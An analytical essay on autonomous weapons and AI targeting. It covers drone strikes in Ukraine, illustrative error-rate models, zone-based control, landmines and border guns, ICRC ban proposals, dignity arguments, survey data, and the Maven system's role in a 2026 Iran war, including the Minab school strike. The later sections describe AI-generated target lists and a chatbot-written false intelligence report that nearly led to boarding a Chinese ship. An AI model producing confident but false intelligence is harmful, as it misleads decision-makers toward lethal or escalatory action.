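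This division affects who should answer for the deaths. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", so laws that depend on individual intent may not cover them. That argument holds for a weapon like the one in the Bakhmut test, but it is weaker here because someone sent an explosive drone to a gas station in a city. A piloted drone sent there could have killed the same three people, and the person who chose the target would have been just as responsible.

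Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, against military recruitment centres as well as gas stations. According to Gwara Media (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that another AI-driven model, the V2U, hit gas stations in Kharkiv that month. Ukraine is also running tests. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that a drone that has no radio link and chooses its own targets had taken part in strikes in occupied Crimea, but was not yet in mass production.

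### How the search area multiplies errors

A simple calculation shows why the same drone can be fairly safe in one place and very dangerous in another:

expected wrongful engagements = civilian objects per square km × area searched × error rate

Here, "civilian object" means anything the sensor could confuse with a target, and "error rate" means the chance that the drone attacks such an object after detecting it. The numbers below are invented.

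| | Populated district | Narrow front line |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian objects per square km | 10 | 0.1 |
| Area searched, in square km | 20 | 1 |
| Error rate | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Expected wrongful engagements | 1 | 0.0005 |

The same software is used in both columns, and it correctly identifies 99.5 per cent of the civilian objects it encounters. The expected number of errors is still 2,000 times as high in the district, because civilian objects are 100 times denser there and the drone searches 20 times as much ground. To make the district as safe as the front line by improving recognition alone, engineers would have to reduce the error rate to 1 in 400,000.

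A drone that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 200 metres wide covers 20 square kilometres in an hour and one square kilometre in three minutes. Shortening the flight reduces the area the drone can search, which makes it one of the easiest safety measures available.

The formula gives the expected number of errors for a weapon that can keep attacking, but a drone that destroys itself can make only one. If there is no real target in the district and the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks one of the 200 civilian objects is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Ten drones that each search the whole district would make about six wrongful attacks. Ten that divide the district between them would make about one, so the number of wrongful attacks depends on coordination as well as on the number of drones. These figures also assume that the drones do not share a fault, such as mistaking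 every school bus for a troop carrier.

The share of attacks that are wrongful also depends on the number of real targets. Suppose the district contains two enemy vehicles, and a force that can keep attacking finds 90 per cent of such vehicles. On average it would make 1.8 correct attacks and one wrongful attack, so more than a third of its attacks would be wrongful. If the same two vehicles were on the front line, almost every attack would be correct. A commander who knows only that the software is "99.5 per cent accurate" cannot tell which of these results to expect.

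The formula predicts few wrongful engagements for Harpy despite its huge search area. If one civilian transmitter per 1,000 square kilometres resembled a radar, searching that whole area would produce only 0.005 wrongful engagements on average at the same error rate. But the formula counts only mistaken targets, not bystanders near a correct one. Attacking the radar on the hospital roof would add nothing to the total, although it could be the worst error.

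### Control by map and program

If a person cannot approve each attack, a commander might still decide what a drone may attack, and where and when. Michael Carey, who heads an AI governance association, argues for this approach in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an essay for the Lieber Institute, a West Point institute on the law of war. Approving each attack requires a radio link, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare. Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three, and that an officer who approves a machine's targets within seconds merely accepts its choices.

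The first part of Carey's two-part proposal is a program that specifies which classes of target a drone may attack, the rules it follows, and how much it may do on its own. Aegis crews already choose among such programs. But a ship moves slowly and stays near its commander, while a drone may cross a village, friendly troops and empty enemy ground in one flight. If the drone has no communications link, no one can change its program during the flight.

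The second part is therefore a map on which commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each, and set the highest level of autonomy allowed there for a limited period. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a certified drone could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and others would need direct human control. The drone would carry the map and a clock. It would change its program when it crossed from one cell into another, and switch to its most restrictive mode when a period expired.

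Armies already use similar tools, such as no-fire areas and "kill boxes", blocks of ground that they open to attack for a set time. The plan also leaves a record, so after a wrongful engagement investigators could ask who classified the cell, whether the drone deserved its rating, and whether the operation justified the risk. The map limits the first two factors in the calculation, and certification limits the third.

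The first difficulty is that civilians move. In a one-hour window, a person on foot can enter a cell from five kilometres away, and a car at 40 km/h from 40 kilometres away. A cell that was empty when an officer approved it may contain a family by the time the drone arrives. The plan works best where fighting has made roads nearly impassable or where troops can watch the approaches. Near any inhabited place, the window must be limited to minutes. Carey acknowledges that keeping the map accurate as the battle moves is "the real work".

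Jamming is less of a problem for the map, because the boundaries are already on board, but a drone without satellite navigation gradually loses track of its position. If it could be 300 metres from its calculated position, planners would have to keep that calculated position at least 300 metres inside every edge of a cell to be safe. In a cell one kilometre square, that leaves only 16 per cent of the area. Carey would refuse to certify a drone for a cell where its navigation was too imprecise, and with small cells that could exclude many cheap drones. Jamming also prevents a recall. If medics set up a field hospital in an open cell, operators could not call the drone off before the window closed.

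Deception is harder to deal with, since the enemy can observe the battlefield too. False satellite signals could make a drone miscalculate its position and place itself in a different cell. Decoy vehicles could draw attacks, which would waste drones if the decoys were in an empty field and kill people if the enemy put them beside an occupied house. If soldiers learn that drones hold fire around hospitals, some will move there. Certification tests would have to include opponents who try these tactics.

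The record would show what the commander authorised, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that no one can verify what a jammed drone's sensors detected, even after the strike. A drone that explodes also destroys most of the evidence on board, and in Zaporizhzhia some of the best evidence came from drones that had failed to detonate. Requiring drones to store sensor data in a part likely to survive would help, but only if investigators could reach the wreckage.

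The Bakhmut test would partly satisfy the plan, since the drones flew to a limited section of the front, but it would not satisfy the program, because "everything" is not a class of target. The Zaporizhzhia attack would violate the map, because a city street should not be in a cell with full autonomy. But Russia reportedly chose the gas station on purpose, and a system of zones restrains only a military that wants to avoid hitting civilians.

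### Piloting, cables and shells

Carey goes too far in calling a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions "worse than none at all". Human approval is valuable wherever it is feasible, and where it isn't, a military can use zones. The choice also depends on the available alternatives.

A remotely piloted drone lets a person look at the target just before the attack and break off if a child appears. But jamming or the curve of the earth can block its radio link, and the pilot has to be fairly near. Russia has formed a unit, Rubicon, to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025). That is a strong reason to move pilots away from the front, but it does not by itself require a machine to choose the targets. Fedorov told the outlet that he wanted operators to be able to fly battlefield drones from any city in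 Ukraine.

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by sending video and receiving commands through a thin cable that unwinds behind them. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot. But fibre-optic drones now routinely fly farther than the three to five kilometres that the Bakhmut drones reportedly flew, so for a similar mission today, a military would have to show why a cable would not be adequate. The case for autonomous search is stronger at long range, or when there are more targets than the available pilots can handle.

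If the target cannot move, a person can choose it beforehand, so the drone does not need to search. Recognition software could still improve the drone's aim over the last few metres.

Whether an autonomous weapon is safer than artillery depends on how far the weapon has to search. Defenders of autonomous weapons often argue that one that checks before it strikes should be safer than a shell, which cannot see what it will hit, even if the weapon sometimes errs. Suppose a shell destroys everything within 50 metres of where it lands, an area of about 0.008 square kilometres. With the densities used above, it would hit an average of 0.08 civilian objects in the district and 0.0008 on the front line. The searching drone would hit more in the district (1, or 0.63 if it can attack only once) and fewer on the front line (0.0005).

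So on the narrow front line the drone is slightly safer than a single shell, but in the district it is about eight times as dangerous, even if it can attack only once. Artillery crews often fire many shells, which would make the comparison more favourable to the drone, but they need some idea of where the enemy is before they fire. A drone that checks a location someone has already chosen could be safer than either, because it would endanger only a small area, as a shell does, and could still abort the attack.

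## Weapons triggered by people: landmines and border guns

The drones in the Bakhmut test reportedly attacked any person their software recognised. Two older kinds of weapon are also triggered by people. An anti-personnel landmine explodes when someone steps on it or catches a tripwire, and a border gun uses cameras and heat sensors to find anyone who enters a forbidden strip of land. Both detect people reliably, but it is harder to judge whether a person is a fighter, a civilian, or a wounded or surrendering soldier.

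### A weapon that outlasts its war

The ICRC calls such mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons" and contrasts them with command-detonated mines, which a soldier sets off. The soldier can look at who is approaching and let a child pass.

A mine's trigger may work as well after thirty years as on the first day, but the people who walk over it change. During the fighting, the ground between two armies may be almost empty of civilians. Farmers return to it afterwards, when the maps may be lost and the soldiers who laid the mines may have died, and nobody can switch the mines off from a distance.

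An invented example shows how much this matters. An army lays 1,000 mines at scattered points along a front. During a two-year war, an average of ten enemy soldiers and half a civilian pass each mine per year, and each passer-by has a 1 in 100 chance of stepping on it. For the next 28 years, no soldiers pass the mines, but an average of five civilians pass each one per year.

| Period | Soldiers hit | Civilians hit |
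|---|---|---|
| Two years of war | 181 | 9 |
| Next 28 years, without timers | 0 | 611 |
| Next 28 years, if timers disable 95% of the remaining mines | 0 | 31 |
| Next 28 years, if timers disable 99.9% of them | 0 | Fewer than 1 |

By the end of the war, 95 per cent of the explosions have hit soldiers, and the army might call the mines accurate. Over thirty years, the share is 23 per cent, although no mine has malfunctioned. Even with timers that disarm the mines, a failure rate of one in twenty would leave enough active mines to hit three times as many civilians after the war as during it.

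Very reliable timers would solve most of this problem, which is the best argument for "smart" mines that destroy or disable themselves. For many types of mine, the 1996 rules require something close to the last row, with no more than one mine in 1,000 still working 120 days after troops lay it. But a timer does not help an active mine distinguish a soldier from a refugee. People clearing the ground afterwards must also treat every mine as live, because they cannot see which timers have failed.

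States restricted mines before they banned any landmines. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them. A 1980 protocol restricted landmines, and its 1996 revision added requirements for fences and monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states still considered this insufficient, and in 1997 they banned mines designed for a person to set off but left anti-vehicle mines legal.

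The ICRC credits the ban with greatly reducing the number of mine victims, though several military powers never joined it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. A podcast episode from the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog lists border security, smart mines and low cost among the usual justifications for returning to mines, and rejects all of them.

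Even if every mine worked perfectly, the commander would have to be satisfied in advance that every strike would be lawful. For a mine without a timer, that includes strikes on anyone who might walk past over the following decades.

### A gun in a closed zone

A border gun avoids many of the landmine's faults. South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s, combines cameras, a heat sensor and a machine gun on a fixed mount. It also has a microphone and a loudspeaker for challenging intruders and requesting a password. A company spokesman said it could not fire at people automatically, but other accounts describe an automatic mode, which would make it an autonomous weapon.

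The gun was meant for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, a strip about 250 kilometres long and four wide. This is about as favourable as a land environment can be, because fences keep most people out, the ground in front of the gun stays the same, and guards can watch the video and switch the gun off. If almost nobody is allowed in, almost any human shape is an intruder, though not necessarily a lawful target.

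| Person in the zone | What the sensors detect | What matters for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier on a raid | An armed adult moving south | The soldier is fighting |
| A soldier who is defecting | An armed adult moving south | The soldier wants to surrender |
| A wounded soldier | A body moving slowly, close to the ground | The soldier may be unable to fight |
| A lost villager | An adult, perhaps carrying a tool | The villager is a civilian |

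Someone crossing the border from North Korea may be a defector. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across at Panmunjom while his comrades shot at him, and South Korean soldiers crawled out to drag him to safety. A sensor might have registered only an enemy uniform approaching fast amid gunfire. In 2012 another North Korean soldier crossed the fences unnoticed and knocked on a barracks door. South Korea might want machines to watch the border because guards can miss people, as they missed him, but a gun that fired at everyone it detected could have killed him.

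Engineers could program a gun to hold fire when someone raises both arms. That would save some people, but the ICRC points out that no agreed gesture of surrender exists. States even disagree about a white flag, which some take as surrender and others as a wish to talk. A wounded soldier may lie still, or wave incoherently in pain. Whether a civilian is a lawful target can also depend on motive. Two thefts of weapons from a base could look the same on camera, but a civilian who steals them to sell does not become a lawful target, while one who steals them for the enemy does, for as long as the theft lasts.

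In a 2019 policy note for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, Maya Brehm warns that people inside a closed zone may have to show that they are not targets. The law of war puts the burden on the attacker, who must presume in case of doubt that a person is a civilian. Requiring a password shifts that burden to the person challenged, and someone who is deaf, lost or frightened may not answer.

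The usual reasons for delegation, too little time and unreliable communications, are weak for border guns. Someone walking at 5 km/h takes 24 minutes to cover two kilometres, and a soldier running at 15 km/h takes four minutes to cover one, whereas a ship's crew may have only seconds to react. The gun does not move, so a cable can connect it to a guard post, and jamming need not cut the link. A machine could therefore watch the strip and raise the alarm while a guard decides whether to shoot, call out or send a patrol. The case for automatic fire would be stronger in a mass assault, when hundreds of soldiers might cross at once, but guards could switch the gun to automatic after seeing the assault begin.

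A border gun would thus rate well for environment and fairly well for scope of impact, since it cannot leave its post and a guard can stop it. Its rating for task complexity depends on whether the task is only to detect a person, which is simple, or also to judge that person's status, which is complex even in a fenced area.

### What human judgement adds, and how it fails

People also misjudge whom they are shooting at. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of Rangers, elite American infantry, in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers,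 one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

All the evidence was consistent, but the reports may not have been independent. Soldiers who have heard that the enemy is close are likely to interpret movement as the enemy, as are gunners who have heard the snipers' report. According to the official account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, several Patriot crews reinforced one another's mistake in a similar way. Exhaustion probably made it harder to question the reports.

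Ramos nevertheless concludes that a person should keep the lethal decision in close combat on the ground, but allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and context to work out which. The firefight is weak evidence for this view, because human judgement failed there. It better supports another of Ramos's suggestions, that software that could compare the reports and point out contradictions might have changed the outcome. Such software would give the commander a reason to pause but would not choose the target.

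Having a human make the decision did help after the shooting. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own, which gave the victims someone to hold to account. Investigators could also question someone who knew what the platoon had believed and why, which helps others learn from the error.

Ramos also argues that AI "structurally" cannot replace human judgement in ground combat, because it computes and does not judge. But one human error cannot show that machines will always have this limit. If software became better than soldiers at telling the injured child from the bomber, accuracy would be a reason to use the machine, though some opponents would still object.

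### The case for banning weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. Its legal argument begins with the point that a person's status, unlike a tank's, can change quickly. A commander cannot assess a person the weapon has not yet found, and a general target profile cannot include every sign that someone has become protected from attack.

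The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a swarm of such weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury can be expected to strike people already out of the fight. It says that using the swarm might, depending on the circumstances, break that rule even if every target was originally an enemy soldier.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also describes dangers outside war. Police might adopt the weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. The paper proposes banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording similar to the mine treaty's. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profiles represent a person in some other way, so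 a manufacturer could not easily escape it by replacing a pressure plate with a camera.

The ICRC's proposal is narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons, as one of its officials stressed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It would leave Phalanx and Harpy legal, subject to limits. The other category the ICRC wants to ban is weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict.

International law has protected people more strictly than objects before. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle, and still permit lasers against equipment. The ICRC thinks early bans work best because no army has to give up a weapon it already relies on. But treaty talks still have no mandate, and if the reports from Ukraine are right, it is too late to ban autonomous weapons that target people before their first use.

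Compliance with a ban would be harder to check than for blinding lasers, which inspectors can recognise from their hardware, because a software update could switch a drone from attacking only vehicles to attacking people. A ban could still deter open sales and give soldiers a clear rule, but it would not stop a state willing to hide the update.

### Wrong even without errors?

The three criteria account for harm to people who should not have been attacked, but not for the possibility that a machine also wrongs an enemy soldier it correctly identifies. Brehm's note for Article 36 distinguishes "targeting the wrong people", which better sensors could reduce, from "targeting people wrongly", which they would not resolve.

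The dignity argument holds that killing someone requires a reason that applies to that person at that moment. Someone must understand what the death means and be free to hold back, even when the law permits the attack. If programmers and commanders fix a target profile in advance, nobody considers the individual who later matches it, and that person is treated as an object to be sorted. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

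Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, added the victim's perspective. He argued that a person facing a machine has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". On this view, the chance to appeal has value even if the appeal fails, so the argument does not depend on soldiers often showing mercy.

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) quote Heyns and make a related claim that killing with autonomous weapons is always systematic. Defenders of the weapons point out that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was cold and organised. In the Boer War, for example, British forces under Herbert Kitchener cleared the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured or wounded. Such systems put people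 in a fixed category and give them no chance to show that they do not belong there. They also spread responsibility so widely that those who kill feel less of it. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons would intensify both effects.

The historical comparison is better support for a warning than for a claim about every case. People ran Kitchener's campaign and chose to include women and children. A weapon programmed to attack only tanks is also systematic, but it would not have carried out that policy. The danger is greatest when a weapon targets a kind of person and is cheap enough to use in large numbers.

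In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues, like the ICRC, that the people who choose the targeting rules make the decision to kill, and the machine only carries out those rules. Heller also accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls every emotion. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, as the firefight in Khowst illustrates. Heller expects machines eventually to comply with the law of war better than people do, and thinks soldiers' anger and stress do far more harm than their compassion does good.

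He adds that these moral objections rest on a romantic picture of war in which most killing is face to face. This is a strong reply to Heyns, because a soldier under artillery fire cannot appeal to anyone either, yet few people think every shell violates human dignity.

Renic and Schwarz agree that people always make the decision, but they consider this claim incomplete. Developers program modern systems but also train them on data, so the people responsible may not know exactly what rule the machine has learned. Renic and Schwarz also cite the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, who argues that designers who leave all the critical decisions to a machine have delegated responsibility for legal and ethical judgements to it.

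A landmine makes the disagreement clearer because its rule is easy to see. The soldier who laid it decided that anyone heavy enough to set it off should die there. When a farmer steps on it thirty years later, Heller can say that a human made the decision, which helps to establish who is to blame. But the soldier chose only a category of people, and no human ever made a decision about the farmer as an individual, which is the dignity argument's concern.

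The dignity argument does not clearly explain why machines may attack objects but not people. A missile that attacks a warship on its own may kill two hundred sailors, none of whom could appeal to anyone. If a machine may never choose to kill a person, it is hard to see why it may kill people by choosing to attack their ship. Article 36 partly accepts this point, saying that many of its objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, though limited uses might be justifiable. The ICRC's legal argument explains the distinction between people and objects better, because a warship's status is much more stable than a person's.

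The more accurate machines become, the more wrongful deaths this objection would require us to accept. If soldiers wrongly kill ten people in every 1,000 attacks and a machine would wrongly kill one, someone who rejects the machine on principle must accept nine more wrongful deaths, and those nine people had dignity too. Ramos suggests having software warn soldiers about likely mistakes while leaving the decision to them. In this example, that might reduce the wrongful deaths to three or four, which is still two or three more than with the machine.

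Adding another row to the table of criteria cannot settle this disagreement. A state that accepts the dignity argument should rule out machines that target people before it estimates any error rates, while one that accepts Heller's reply should compare these machines with soldiers, as it would any other option.

### What the public accepts

Public opinion has some legal relevance because the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war, refers to "the dictates of public conscience". *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, conducted between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). They also rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never be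 allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | AI analyses satellite images to find supply routes | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
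| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People in all nine countries agreed strongly that machines should never make lethal decisions alone, yet in eight of them they also leaned towards accepting a machine that does.

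The wording probably explains part of this contradiction. The question described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which might suggest something like Phalanx. It mentioned neither someone trying to surrender nor a drone hunting individual soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues expect a question about an offensive weapon to show a stronger link between moral opposition and low support.

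Belief in the benefits of AI predicted support for the autonomous system about four times as strongly as principled opposition predicted rejection of it (0.74 against −0.17 on a standardised scale). Across all six uses together, principled opposition made almost no difference to support. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have it.

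The averages may overstate support because people who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to rate none of the six uses. Respondents who rated none, mostly because they chose "cannot assess", made up 28.5 per cent of the sample in France and 6.6 per cent in China. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and South Korea, where respondents might have had a particular weapon in mind.

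## Target lists made by AI and approved by people: Maven in the 2026 Iran war

In its 2026 war on Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that searches intelligence for possible targets and proposes them to officers. It keeps a person in the loop, because the officers decide what to attack. On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. Nobody has established what part AI played in that strike, but requiring a commander to decide on each target did not prevent it.

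### From raw data to a strike

Project Maven initially focused on computer vision, software that finds objects in images and video. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that Maven's first chief wanted a project that would demonstrate the future of war. The current system, made by the software company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence.

Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, outlines Maven's role against Iran in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. AI systems combined intelligence from hundreds of sources, and Maven identified and ranked targets. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, provided further reasoning within Maven. The US military has not said what Claude contributed to any particular target.

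| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Merges reports from many sources | Analysts maintain the official target database, largely by hand |
| Propose | Identifies targets and ranks them | Analysts may check the intelligence behind a target, but this vetting is optional |
| Decide | Presents its recommendation | A commander decides whether to strike and must tell military objects from civilian ones |

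Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that with AI, processes that used to take hours or days now take seconds. Some of the time saved had little to do with choosing targets. According to a general whom Brennan cites, intelligence about threats now reaches American cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Sending these warnings is an easy task to delegate, since a false one may make a pilot turn away needlessly but does not select anyone for attack. An error in a target list is more dangerous because it can lead to a strike.

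### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces struck more than 13,000 targets within 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, according to Brennan.

The time spent on each target can't be calculated from these figures, because it depends on how many people reviewed the list and when they started, and neither is public. Ten people each working one 12-hour shift would have had about seven minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while 100 people would have had more than an hour. Central Command also reviewed targets before the war, so some may have received much more attention than the pace of the first day suggests.

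There are signs that the military was short of both time to check targets and people capable of checking them. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for such jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

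Israel's war in Gaza suggests that human approval can become a formality under such pressure. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. No comparable figure exists for Maven, and identifying a person is a different task from identifying a building.

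### The school in Minab

The missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the opening hour of the war, while children were in class. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. According to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children.

The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but at some point it had become a school. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record, and that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

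The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. War planners had also seen the problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

O'Connor reports that American officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. "Ignored" may be too strong for the 2019 note, since it never reached commanders. The repeated reviews are harder to excuse. Vetting might have uncovered the mistake, and a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the target.

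Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Both companies have an interest in saying so, but neither statement contradicts the officials' account, since Maven could have worked as designed while using a false record. Palantir has since changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. The change suggests that the company saw room for a check at that step, though it is not an admission of fault.

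A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the military site next door, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. This fits the explanation that the strike relied on an old record, because an officer who believes that a building belongs to the navy will aim at it on purpose. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the attack was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack, which is a different charge from deliberately attacking civilians.

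The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had still not published its own findings on 26 November, nine months after the attack. In May, Cooper acknowledged that the inquiry linked the strike to an American missile, according to Shalev. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a related intelligence review had been slow to start. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July.

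It is therefore unclear whether Maven proposed the school or planners took it from the database themselves. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not establish that the school was one of them. If Maven proposed it, no one has said whether the officers who approved it saw the date of the imagery. Planners working by hand from the same record could have made the same mistake, as American planners did before such software existed. The best-supported explanation is a failure to keep records up to date. AI may have made that failure more dangerous by turning old records into strikes faster than people could check them.

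### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN disclosed another error from the same war. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials learned that the report was wrong.

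Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) summarises how CNN's sources explained the error. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

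Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. Geo News credits unnamed officials. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding that AI had generated the report, even though the analyst had used the chatbot to write it. Keating notes that CNN's account is unclear about how anyone discovered the error. CNN could not learn what the cargo really was, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. No one has identified the chatbot, so the incident is not evidence about Maven.

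The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A standard report looks the same whether a team spent a week on it or a chatbot wrote it in a minute. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from. Experiments on automation bias suggest the same danger. Once the report had circulated, many units could believe it without separate evidence.

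Boarding a ship is not in itself a lethal decision, and inspecting the cargo would have exposed the mistake, but only after armed troops were aboard. If the crew had resisted, people might have died, and China might have responded with force. An error on one analyst's screen could thus have led to a confrontation between two nuclear powers. The error was still reversible while the operation was being prepared, because aircraft can turn back. The attack in Minab could not be reversed once the missile had hit.

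Sources told CNN that similar errors had occurred in other parts of the intelligence community, and officials said that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. This makes the same software fault less likely to affect every office, but it also means that fixing one tool, such as the chatbot, would not fix the others.

### How volume widens the scope

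Choosing buildings to attack is a complex task because whether a building is a lawful target depends on what people use it for, which may not be visible from outside. The environment is also open, but it changed unusually slowly. Conditions in Minab changed over years, rather than within minutes as they did near a Patriot battery, so analysts would have had ample time to notice, and one did.

The need for speed is a poor reason to rush the check on a building, since a building cannot move and the United States chose the day the war began. A fast first wave may be militarily valuable if it catches commanders or mobile launchers before they disperse, but this building had been on file for years, so staff could have checked it before the attack without giving up surprise.

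The scope of a single strike is limited to the target and its surroundings. A list widens it, because the errors multiply with the number of targets:

wrongful strikes = targets × share of the list that is wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss

The numbers in this example are invented. They are based on the assumption that the AI list is twice as accurate as the manual one, but that reviewers have less time for each target and miss more errors.

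| | Manual list | AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Targets per day | 50 | 1,000 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 2% | 1% |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 20% | 60% |
| Expected wrongful strikes per day | 0.2 | 6 |
| Expected wrongful strikes per 1,000 targets | 4 | 6 |

The daily figures exaggerate the difference, since the manual staff would need 20 days to work through 1,000 targets. Over those 1,000 strikes, the AI list produces six wrongful strikes, compared with four for the manual list. The timing of the errors differs more. On the manual list, the first wrongful strike would come after five days on average, with about 750 targets left, so commanders could stop, find the cause and recheck the rest. On the AI list, all six could happen before anyone had examined the first strike site, even if a person approved each strike.

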